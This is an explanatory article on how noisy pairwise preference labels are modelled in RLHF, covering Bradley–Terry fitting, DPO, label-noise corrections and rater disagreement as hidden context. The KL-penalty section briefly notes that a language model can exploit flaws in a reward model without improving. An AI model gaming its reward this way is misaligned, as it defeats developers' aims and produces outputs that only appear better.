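# Noisy Pairwise Preference Labels as Answers from a Pool of Raters

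## Pairwise labels and how models are trained on them

Developers train AI language models partly on comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two responses to it, then records which response is better as a pairwise label. Raters are often paid workers, and sometimes users of the product or other AI models. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce more of what raters prefer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it played a large part in the success of the first ChatGPT.

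Comparisons are well suited to training chatbots because much of what people ask has no single correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives tone, politeness and creativity as examples of qualities that are hard to write down as one correct response. Picking the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

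But raters disagree. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and found that they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported 72%. Raters choosing at random would agree half the time. So a second rater often gives a different answer to the same comparison, and researchers interpret that difference in different ways.

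### One comparison, ten labels

In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert shows students two chatbots' responses to the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." Poem A is in neat couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. Poem B rhymes loosely and has a joke about three-second memories. Suppose a developer collects ten labels on this pair, and seven go to A and three to B.

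Perhaps every rater is unsure because the poems are close. All ten would then lean mildly towards A, and each would pick A about seven times in ten if asked many times. The three votes for B would be the result of slips or passing moods.

Or perhaps everyone has a firm preference, with 70% of people wanting A because they like couplets and 30% wanting B because they like the joke, and each person would give the same answer again next week.

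Alternatively, the raters may have no real preference between the goldfish poems. The form requires a choice, so they decide by something incidental, such as which poem was on the left. If ten raters each chose at random, seven or more would pick a given poem about 17% of the time. A real dataset could easily contain all of these cases.

### Asking someone else, and asking again

To learn more, a developer can ask different people to make the same comparison or ask the same person again, which is called a same-rater repeat.

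Some research datasets routinely include labels from several people for each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why raters disagree, uses two of them. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four labels each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. The agreement rates from the InstructGPT and summary projects also come from comparing different people's labels.

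To check whether one person's judgments are consistent, researchers sometimes use similar prompts in place of exact repeats. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched two datasets of human preference scores, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had answered, and counted a pair as inconsistent when the scores differed by 15 or more points. Because the prompts weren't identical, some of those differences may be sensible reactions to a changed question.

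Asking the same rater twice gives a developer information that asking two different raters does not. If answers to a comparison split 70–30, two different raters disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), whether every rater is unsure or the population is firmly divided. When the same rater answers twice, an unsure rater with no memory of the first answer flips 42% of the time, and a firm rater never does. The covariance between a rater's two answers measures this difference.

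### What a training set keeps

Most training sets have one label per comparison, so they contain neither kind of repetition. A typical record, as Liu and colleagues describe it, consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one, with no field for the rater. Their example is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added a note about checking recent sources, and the rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The example comes from PRISM, which does identify the rater and includes demographic details for 1,500 participants in 75 countries. That information is lost when the data is converted to the format required for standard training.

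*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly raters prefer one response, is a good indication of normal practice. It uses MultiPref, whose labels come from a pool of 227 raters, and keeps one randomly chosen label of the four on each comparison to "simulate typical RLHF data collection". It also ignores ties, which make up 26% of the annotations. Raters may say that A is much better or only slightly better, but developers commonly reduce these graded answers to A or B before training, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

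Labels are anonymous when there is no record of which ones came from the same rater. Anonymity in this sense is separate from privacy. The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), aims to make its 3,603 raters untraceable as individuals, yet its compilers know how many comparisons each rater labelled (the median was 67). Even when the raters are known, they may not have labelled the same items. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed datasets with at least two raters on every response, and many open datasets didn't qualify, some because each person in a diverse group had rated a separate batch.

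### Win rates and scores

The win rate of A over B is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers A to B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines it over a whole target population of raters, and the people who gave labels are a sample of that population. For the goldfish poems, the best estimate from ten labels is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%. This example assumes the true win rate is 70%.

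A reward model is a function, fitted to the labels, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that has a single output.

To connect scores with labels they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

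P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the gap between the scores matters. Scores of 0.85 and 0 give the same probability as scores of 100.85 and 100.

Solving the formula for the gap gives ln(p / (1 − p)), the log of the odds, where p is the win rate. For the poems, the gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero, a 90% win rate gives 2.2 and a 99% win rate gives 4.6, while a unanimous vote gives no finite gap.

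For a single pair this assumes almost nothing, since some gap matches any win rate other than 0 or 100%. With a third response, it restricts which win rates are possible. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the gaps add up to 1.69, which implies that A beats C 84% of the time, but real raters may pick A over C more or less often than that.

Fitting the scores means choosing them to make a total loss as small as possible. The loss for one label is

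loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is the negative log of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. With the gap at 0.85, each vote for A costs −ln 0.7, or 0.36, and each vote for B costs −ln 0.3, or 1.20. The average over the ten labels is 0.61. A gap of zero would bring the average to 0.69 and a gap of 3 would bring it to 0.95. Nothing beats 0.85, and it's easy to see why: at that point each vote for A pushes the gap up with a force of 0.3, each vote for B pushes it down with a force of 0.7, and seven of one exactly balance three of the other.

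The loss ignores which rater gave each label. Ten unsure raters who each pick a response 70% of the time produce, on average, the same gap in scores as ten firm raters of whom seven always pick it and three never do. When there are many responses, the ideal fit ranks them by Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against the responses it is compared with.

With only one label per comparison, every result is unanimous, so a reward model that could score each pair separately would push the gap between the two scores towards infinity. In practice one network scores all the responses and has to rely on features, such as rhyme or length, that recur across many comparisons. It can therefore learn something like a 70% preference from many similar pairs with one vote each. It can still overfit, though. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses at a time, which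 yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping the pairs from each prompt together prevented this.

### From scores to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that developers have already trained to imitate good example answers. They let this model write responses to a large set of prompts, have the reward model score each response, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring responses more likely. The pairwise labels play no direct part at this stage; they have done their work through the scores. The quantity that training maximises is

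average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the model in training and π₀ the starting model. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the responses that π itself writes. It is zero when the two models match and grows as π moves away. Developers subtract it because the reward model is imperfect: without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the language model can drift into responses that exploit flaws in the scoring without being any better. The penalty also preserves variety, according to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, where training might otherwise collapse onto single high-scoring answers.

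The developer sets the strength of the penalty through β. The model that maximises the whole expression gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either goldfish poem. With β at 1, the trained model writes A 7/3 times as often as B, which reproduces the 70–30 split in the labels. With β at 0.1, the ratio is (7/3)^10, or roughly 4,800 to one, so the model almost always writes A even though only 70% of the labels favoured it.

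Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed for reaching the same goal without a separate reward model. They turned the formula for the best model around. If its probabilities follow from the scores, then the scores follow from its probabilities: r(x, y) equals β × ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another for the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference. The loss for one label becomes

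loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x)) − β ln(π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)))

and the developer trains the language model on it directly. Each label raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with more force when the model currently has the two in the wrong order. The penalty hasn't gone away. It sits inside the loss, in β and π₀. Nor has the treatment of disagreement changed, since for the goldfish poems the best value of the difference inside σ is again 0.85.

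### Where the labels come from in 2026

Developers now use both human and model-generated labels, in large part because of cost. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of a label from a frontier model at under a cent. AI raters are most dominant in evaluation, where developers need enormous numbers of judgements quickly. For training, early studies, mostly on chat, found that AI labels could completely replace human ones. Later work on broader tests, some including reasoning tasks, got the best results by sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

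The companies differ in how they get labels, or at least in what they disclose. Anthropic uses Constitutional AI, in which a model judges which of two responses better follows a written principle. NVIDIA has combined human labels from the data company Scale AI with model feedback. For mathematics and code, developers can often skip preference labels and check answers with a program.

Professional workforces still produce human-labeled datasets for the most popular models, though nobody outside the companies knows the exact balance between human and AI labels in the latest ones. *Lecture 7* of the same course says frontier labs guard human labels as a competitive advantage, even though academic work finds that synthetic labels perform comparably. Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between them is that human labels are noisier but less biased than model-generated ones.

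## The case for one noisy rater

People can give different answers to the same question without changing what they want. Someone who lifts two similar weights may call the first heavier today and the second heavier tomorrow. Preference labels could likewise be imperfect measurements of a single set of preferences, in which case a changed answer is measurement error. A developer who accepts this view needs better measurements but doesn't need a theory of why people disagree.

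### Models of an individual's choices

The idea goes back to Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, a psychology paper from 1927. Each time a person looks at a sample of handwriting, Thurstone supposed, its apparent quality varies a little around a typical value. When comparing two samples, the person picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the apparent qualities are normally distributed, equally variable and independent of each other, then

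P(A preferred to B) = Φ((s(A) − s(B)) / √2)

where s is a sample's typical value, measured in standard deviations of its apparent quality, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 70–30 split would put the two goldfish poems 0.74 apart.

Thurstone's law applies "fundamentally to the judgments of a single observer" who compares each pair many times. To use it on a group whose members each judge once, he had to assume that the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features. A taste for couplets would be one such prejudice.

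R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) is also about individuals. In Luce's rule, every option has a positive value, and the chance of choosing it is its value divided by the total value of all the options. With two options and each value written as exp(r), this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Bradley and Terry were less committed to the idea of a single rater. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) explains that their work grew out of taste tests, and that Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess results in 1929. The formula gives each item a worth and does not specify whether one taster or fifty made the comparisons. Food scientists did care about individual consistency, however. *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (Bradley, 1953) says that judges on a panel looking for small differences between products need not agree with each other,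 but each must be able to repeat their own judgments.

### What flips say about strength

If one person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, how often they flip shows how strongly that person prefers one option to the other. *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) gives the example of three chatbots naming the capital of France. If they answer "Paris", "Lyon" and "Delhi", almost any rater will put Paris first every time. If all three name Paris and differ only in whether they use one word or a full sentence, the rater's order will probably change from one attempt to the next.

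The flip rate therefore measures how strong a preference is. If repeats disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), the rater picks the better response 90% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of 2.2. A developer can set one response's utility to zero and work out the rest from the gaps, which recovers the rater's utilities up to a constant. This requires enough repeats on each pair, and enough pairs to link all the responses, directly or through others.

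Estimating the gap between two scores precisely takes many answers, though. A hundred independent answers that split 70–30 give a gap of 0.85 with a margin of error of about 0.43 either way, and nobody can judge the same two poems a hundred times independently. In practice developers also have to use other comparisons, which works only if a single score per response describes them all. In food research, Bradley fitted the model to 372 comparisons of four versions of a product. It predicted that the favourite would beat the least popular version 83% of the time, and the observed figure was 80%. A formal test found no sign of misfit, and Bradley reports that the model usually fits such data well. However, a good fit doesn't prove that the tasters shared one set of preferences, and some mixtures of tastes produce data that no single Bradley–Terry model fits.

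The gaps are also measured in units of the rater's own noise, which may differ between responses. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of Thurstone's papers, works through three handwriting samples of increasing quality, A, B and C, each harder to judge consistently than the one before. The gap between B and C is one and a half times as large as the gap between A and B, but B beats A and C beats B equally often, 71% of the time, because judgments of the second pair vary more.

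### Close calls and lapses

In the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate falls toward zero as the gap between the two responses' scores grows. At a gap of 10, a rater should choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons, but people press the wrong button more often than that.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran into this problem when they trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and typically answered in three to five seconds. The researchers assumed that on 10% of comparisons the contractor answered at random, because people have a constant chance of error however obvious the right answer is. With a lapse rate of e, the probability of choosing A becomes

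(1 − e) · σ(gap) + e/2

At e = 0.1, this probability stays between 5% and 95%. The table compares a rater who never lapses with one who lapses 10% of the time.

| Gap | Picks the better response, no lapses | Repeat differs, no lapses | Picks the better response, 10% lapses | Repeat differs, 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.85 | 70% | 42% | 68% | 44% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 18% | 86% | 24% |
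| 4.6 | 99% | 2% | 94% | 11% |

Lapses barely matter for close calls, but they cause most of the flips in clear cases, so the flip rate there is a poor guide to the strength of the preference. A developer who ignores lapses will underestimate large gaps. For example, a 90% preference implies a gap of 2.2 if lapses are ignored and 2.8 if they are accounted for.

Allowing for lapses also protects training from bad labels. Suppose the reward model scores A 10 points above B and a contractor accidentally picks B. The ordinary loss for that label is about 10, and it pulls the two scores together almost as hard as any single label can. With a 10% lapse rate, the loss is about 3 and the pull is close to zero.

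Both kinds of error can occur together. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for robots trained on preferences, simulates raters who choose less reliably when the gap is small, then flips their answers at a fixed rate. A fixed flip rate of 5% is the same as a lapse rate of 10%, since half of all random answers are right.

### More labels, or cleaner ones

Taking the majority of repeated answers reduces noise, but it takes many answers to fix one label. If a rater picks the better poem 70% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is right 78% of the time, the majority of five 84%, and the majority of eleven 92%. Majority voting also discards the margin, so votes of 6 to 5 and 11 to 0 produce the same label. Keeping the proportions would be better and would require no extra answers.

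A developer can instead drop the comparisons most likely to be wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that whether this helps depends on the kind of error. They treated one large reward model's preferences as correct, added errors to them, and used DPO to train a smaller model to summarise Reddit posts or answer as an assistant. Some errors were introduced by flipping preferences at a constant rate, and others were concentrated in close calls.

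Constant flips and errors concentrated in close calls did similar damage at the same error rate. Below 30% errors, another 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting point by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Gao and colleagues then kept only the pairs with a large gap between the two responses. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, this filtering removed more than half the data but still improved the results when errors were concentrated in close calls. It didn't help with constant flips, which are just as common among clear cases. Strengthening the KL penalty didn't generally help with either kind of error.

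The filter measured the gaps with the same reward model that defined the truth, an advantage no developer has. The truth is also harder to define with human labels. Gao and colleagues cite error rates of 19–37% for crowd workers, but they count any disagreement with a reference such as expert opinion as an error, even when it may be a difference of taste.

### Keeping what stays the same

Repetition can find unstable comparisons without a known truth. Devine did this with an AI rater in a method called Repeat Ranking. Seven language models answered 2,714 prompts in 62 languages, and GPT-4 ranked each set of seven answers five times, with the answers in a new random order each time. The rankings were surprisingly unstable. Only 8.4% of top answers came top all five times, and 20.2% of bottom answers came bottom every time. (Some of this may be due to the changing order, since model judges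 can be inconsistent in ways that have little to do with quality.)

Devine then scored the agreement among the five rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when the answers' total ranks are all equal. Devine paired the best and worst answers overall for training, then used ORPO, a relative of DPO, to train an 8-billion-parameter model on all the pairs and on the most consistent 75%, 50% and 25%.

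| Training data | Chat score out of 10 (MT-Bench, six languages) | Reading comprehension (Belebele, twelve languages) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.42 | 66.4% |
| All pairs | 7.71 | 53.5% |
| Most consistent 75% | 7.78 | 66.2% |
| Most consistent 50% | 7.91 | 60.2% |
| Most consistent 25% | 7.84 | 66.9% |

Training on the consistent half of the data gave better chat scores than training on all of it. A randomly chosen half did worse than the consistent half in all six languages, so the benefit came from the selection. But the differences are small, the reading scores are erratic, and GPT-4-Turbo graded the chat test. The filter may have partly trained the model to produce answers that GPT-4 consistently rates highly. Filtering also required five times as much ranking.

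A subtler problem with keeping only stable answers is that it exaggerates preferences. Suppose a rater prefers poem A to poem B 70% of the time, and a strict filter keeps a comparison only if five answers all agree. About 17% of such comparisons survive, and 98.6% of the survivors favour A. The reward model then learns a gap of 4.2 between the poems, five times the true gap. It still ranks them correctly, but it treats a mild preference as an overwhelming one. Devine's filter is less strict, but it skews the labels in the same direction.

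### Correcting flipped labels

Other methods keep every comparison and try to work out which labels are wrong. The simplest build one constant flip rate into the loss. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that flips are likelier on some comparisons than on others, for instance when the responses are long. Their method, FA-DPO, replaces the probability p that the rater prefers the response marked as chosen with

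(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

where ε is an estimated flip probability for that comparison. A second, small model predicts ε from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the language model rates them. The two models take turns to train. At ε = 0.5 the label has no effect, and above that it counts as evidence for the response marked as rejected.

When the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labelled comparisons, a small model trained with FA-DPO identified the preferred response 71% of the time, compared with 52% for ordinary DPO and 54% for the best rival. The gain is large, but the flips followed a formula based on features such as length, and FA-DPO was fitting a similar formula. This method could not recover purely random flips. The results without artificial flips are a better guide to real data, and they show a modest gain.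 Accuracy was 73%, against 68% for DPO, and the trained models wrote about equally well.

A single comparison can't separate flips from weak preferences. A 70–30 split fits a gap of 0.85 with no flips, or a gap of 1.1 with 10% of labels flipped. To tell the two apart, these methods have to use patterns across many comparisons and assumptions about what flips look like.

### Raters who differ only in reliability

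A halfway position accepts that raters differ but only in how carefully they judge. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give everyone the same utilities and multiply the gap by a reliability that depends on the rater:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(reliability × gap)

When the gap between two responses is 1, a careful rater with reliability 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a hasty rater with reliability 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A rater with reliability 0 is guessing, and one with negative reliability tends to choose the worse response. Doubling every reliability and halving every gap would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the researchers have to fix part of the reliability formula in advance. If every reliability is positive and raters are assigned to comparisons at random, pooling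 the labels preserves the order of the responses, because every rater tends to choose the better one.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, estimate reliability from the labels themselves. Their method assumes a hidden collective preference and gives each rater a probability η of agreeing with it. If the language model currently gives probability p to the preference a label records, the chance that the label is correct is

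pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If a rater has η = 0.8 and the model gives their label a probability of only p = 0.1, the probability that the label is correct is 31%, so training leans towards the opposite answer. Each rater's η is then updated to the average of this probability over all their labels, and the cycle repeats. The method improved results on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7 points. It also provably recovers the true reliabilities, provided the model's probabilities already match the collective preference.

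Estimating η for each rater requires a record of which labels came from the same rater, and it can make raters with a minority preference look careless. If 30% of raters firmly prefer jokes to couplets, they will often disagree with the collective preference, and their η will fall. Cao and colleagues write that structured disagreements are "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm that learns one preference.

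Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper contains an example, which Bradley later retold, of how pooling judges' choices can hide their preferences. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, tasting each pair of diets five times. One judge chose the three roasts 1, 7 and 7 times, and the other chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. The pooled totals of 8, 12 and 10 show no significant difference between the diets. A test that allows each judge to have different preferences does find a significant difference.

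### When treating disagreement as noise does no harm

Sometimes it doesn't matter whether the variation in labels comes from one rater's changing moods or from differences between raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write the utility of response a as u(a, z), where z is anything that affects the label but is hidden from the reward model, such as the rater's mood or identity. Each response has an average utility ū(a) and a deviation u(a, z) − ū(a).

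By their Theorem 3.2, a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons ranks the responses by average utility if the deviations are independent and identically distributed across responses. The difference between two deviations must also have some chance of falling arbitrarily close to zero, which is true of normal and uniform noise. This is because the win rate of A over B is then the same increasing function of ū(A) − ū(B) for every pair. A response with higher average utility therefore has a higher Borda score, and the fitted scores put the responses in the same order as the Borda scores. A constant lapse rate doesn't change the order, because it pulls every win rate towards 50% by the same proportion.

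Someone who likes poem A more than average because it rhymes will probably like other rhyming poems too, so departures from the average are not independent across responses. They are also not identically distributed when some responses have much higher stakes than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students. Suppose the information has a utility of 10 for the 20% of users who need it and −1 for everyone else. Its average utility is 1.2, but it loses 80% of comparisons with a response that has zero utility for everyone. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data.

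The condition can also fail with a single rater if some responses are harder to judge than others. Suppose response A is worth 1 on average but seems much better on some days than on others, with a standard deviation of 3. B is worth 0.9 and C is worth 0, and both are easy to judge, with standard deviations of 0.1. A beats B 51% of the time and C 63% of the time, while B beats C almost always. A beats each of the others more than half the time, but its Borda score is 0.57 and B's is 0.74, so the reward model ranks B first.

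## The case for a pool of raters

The 70–30 split between the goldfish poems can also reflect different preferences among raters. If 70% of people prefer poem A for its couplets and 30% prefer poem B for its joke, each label is a vote by a randomly drawn rater, and no vote is a mistake. The win rate then estimates the share of people who prefer poem A, as an opinion poll would.

How a developer should treat the three votes for B depends on which reading is right. Standard reward modelling treats raters as interchangeable, as Halpern and colleagues point out, so conflicting answers count as noisy observations of one truth. Many developers go further and take a majority vote before training, which removes the minority's answers. That makes sense if the minority made a mistake, but if they wanted something else, the developer has settled a conflict between people in the majority's favour, perhaps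 without noticing.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues call z, the unrecorded variable in their utility u(a, z), hidden context. For a given z, the rater picks whichever response has the higher utility, so the win rate is an average over z:

p(a, b) = average over z of O(a, b, z)

where O is 1 if u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), 0 if it is smaller and ½ if the two are equal. For the goldfish poems, z could record whether the rater prefers couplets or jokes. The win rate of A is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.7. All the chance is in the draw of z, and once z has a value the answer is certain.

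z is most obviously the rater's identity, but it can also be the labelling instruction. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons that raters judged for helpfulness with others that they judged for harmlessness. Given a dangerous question, the same rater may pick a full answer when judging helpfulness and a refusal when judging harmlessness. If all raters choose this way and half the labels come from each instruction, the win rate is 50% even though the raters agree with each other.

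The hidden context z can also represent a rater's passing mood. If each response has a typical utility and z adds a fresh, normally distributed error to each one, the result is Thurstone's model of a single observer. A noisy rater is therefore a special case of hidden context. We can model one changeable person as a pool of raters, one for each momentary state, each with fixed preferences, and treat each answer as coming from one member of the pool.

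*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student who meets an adviser three times a week, each time offering her a choice between two of three places: the alumni centre, the library and the coffee shop. The student offers each pair 30 times. The adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught. Because she teaches in a different building each day, her choices look confused when they are counted together.

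| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

The totals would be the same if the three days were three people. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), by the same researchers, uses one set of possible results both for many people who each answer once and for one person who answers many times. Neuroscientists have applied the idea within individual people. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes patients whose rankings of five items varied from moment to moment but were consistent at each moment.

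For any one value of z, the utilities put all the responses in order, unless some are tied. So win rates depend only on the share of the pool that holds each ranking. According to *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015), Block and Marschak established in 1960 that random utilities and mixtures of rankings can produce exactly the same win rates.

### Two Bradley–Terry raters don't make a third

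Suppose each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, but raters score the same poems differently. Of three new poems, a has couplets and a joke, b has only the joke, and c has neither. Half the raters care only about couplets, so for them the score gap between a and b is 3 and the gap between b and c is 0. The other half care only about jokes, so their gaps are 0 and 3.

A gap of 3 means a 95.3% chance of picking the better poem, and a gap of 0 means 50%. The pool's win rates are therefore

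p(a, b) = (0.953 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.726

p(b, c) = (0.5 + 0.953) / 2 = 0.726

p(a, c) = (0.953 + 0.953) / 2 = 0.953

Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. A win rate of 0.726 is odds of 2.65 to 1, so a single rater who preferred a to b and b to c at that rate would prefer a to c at odds of about 7 to 1, or 87.6% of the time. The pool's odds are 20 to 1. Every rater has a strong reason to prefer a to c, but half the raters see no difference on each of the other two pairs, which lowers the average win rate for those pairs.

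Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove the general point by going round the loop in both directions. For any Bradley–Terry rater,

p(a, b) × p(b, c) × p(c, a) = p(a, c) × p(c, b) × p(b, a)

because both sides have the same exponentials on top and the same sums underneath. A mixture needn't satisfy this. In the poem example the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.071.

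More data doesn't remove the error. With unlimited labels, split equally among the pairs, the best-fitting single set of scores predicts win rates of 76.5%, 76.5% and 91.4%. It overstates the two smaller preferences and understates the largest one.

If the odds rule fails, the labels didn't all come from one Bradley–Terry rater with fixed scores, but they may still have come from one rater. Someone who cares about couplets on half of all days and jokes on the other half would give the same win rates. A single rater whose noise has a different shape from the one Bradley–Terry assumes could also break the rule.

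Nor does passing the test show that there was one rater. Imagine 105 people who never change their minds:

| Ranking, best first | People |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 40 |
| b, a, c | 24 |
| a, c, b | 20 |
| c, a, b | 10 |
| b, c, a | 6 |
| c, b, a | 5 |

Poem a beats b with 70 votes out of 105, b beats c with 70, and a beats c with 84. These odds of 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. None of the raters was unsure, but a developer who took the fit at face value would conclude that they were all mildly unsure.

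### Majority cycles

The adviser's timetable is a version of a voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three raters rank poems a, b and c in the orders abc, bca and cab. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each rater is consistent.

No reward model can reproduce this cycle, since poem a would have to score higher than b, b higher than c, and c higher than a. When each pair has the same number of labels, the fitted Bradley–Terry model gives all three poems the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual split was two to one.

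A genuine majority cycle rules out every model in which each response has one score and the higher-scoring response wins more than half the time, including the Bradley–Terry model with or without a constant lapse rate. Each rater may still be consistent, and Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober criticise many psychologists for assuming that a cycle rules this out.

Small samples also produce cycles by accident. If the true win rate on all three pairs is 50%, and a developer collects an odd number of independent labels on each, the observed majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time. The most cited evidence for inconsistent preferences had the same kind of problem. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed people each pair from a set of five gambles 20 times and reported cycles in their majority choices. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable test and found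 only one statistically significant violation of transitivity.

### A test that every pool must pass

Pools of consistent rankings do have limits. Consider the statements "a is better than b", "b is better than c" and "c is better than a". A consistent rater can agree with at most two of them, because all three together make a circle. The average number of agreements across a pool can't exceed two either, so

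p(a, b) + p(b, c) + p(c, a) ≤ 2

The same limit applies to the circle in the other direction, so the sum must also be at least 1. Psychologists call these limits the triangle inequalities.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober contrast the first adviser with a second, who picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. The sum for the second adviser is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3, or 2.1, even though these choices have no majority cycle and look more sensible than the first adviser's. Given the first two rates, anyone choosing by distance, from any mixture of starting points, would have to pick the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

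| Source of the answers | a over b | b over c | a over c | Odds multiply | No majority cycle | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry rater | 72.6% | 72.6% | 87.6% | Yes | Yes | 1.58 |
| Couplet and joke lovers | 72.6% | 72.6% | 95.3% | No | Yes | 1.50 |
| First adviser | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% | No | No | 2.00 |
| Second adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | No | Yes | 2.10 |

If the labels fail the triangle test, they did not all come from consistent rankings in one pool. The cause may be how the developer collected them. If one batch of raters compares a with b and b with c, and a batch with different tastes compares c with a, the sum of the three win rates can exceed 2 even though every rater is consistent. Careless answers can also push the sum above 2 if they are concentrated on one pair. Carelessness spread evenly across the pairs can't, because it moves each win rate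 towards 50%, and three win rates of 50% add up to 1.5.

People's choices usually stay within these limits. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reanalysed 107 data sets from earlier studies, each with answers from many participants. Twelve broke the limits, but only four did so by a statistically significant margin, fewer than the five or so that chance alone could produce. None of these data sets involved judging chatbots, though.

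AI raters may be less consistent. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) tested 20 openly available language models on choices between gambles, using the probability each model assigned to each option. It found substantial and systematic inconsistency in many of the models. The study left out closed models such as GPT-5, and a model that is inconsistent about gambles may be more consistent when comparing poems. Still, a developer can't assume that AI labels come from a pool of consistent rankings.

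### What a pass leaves open

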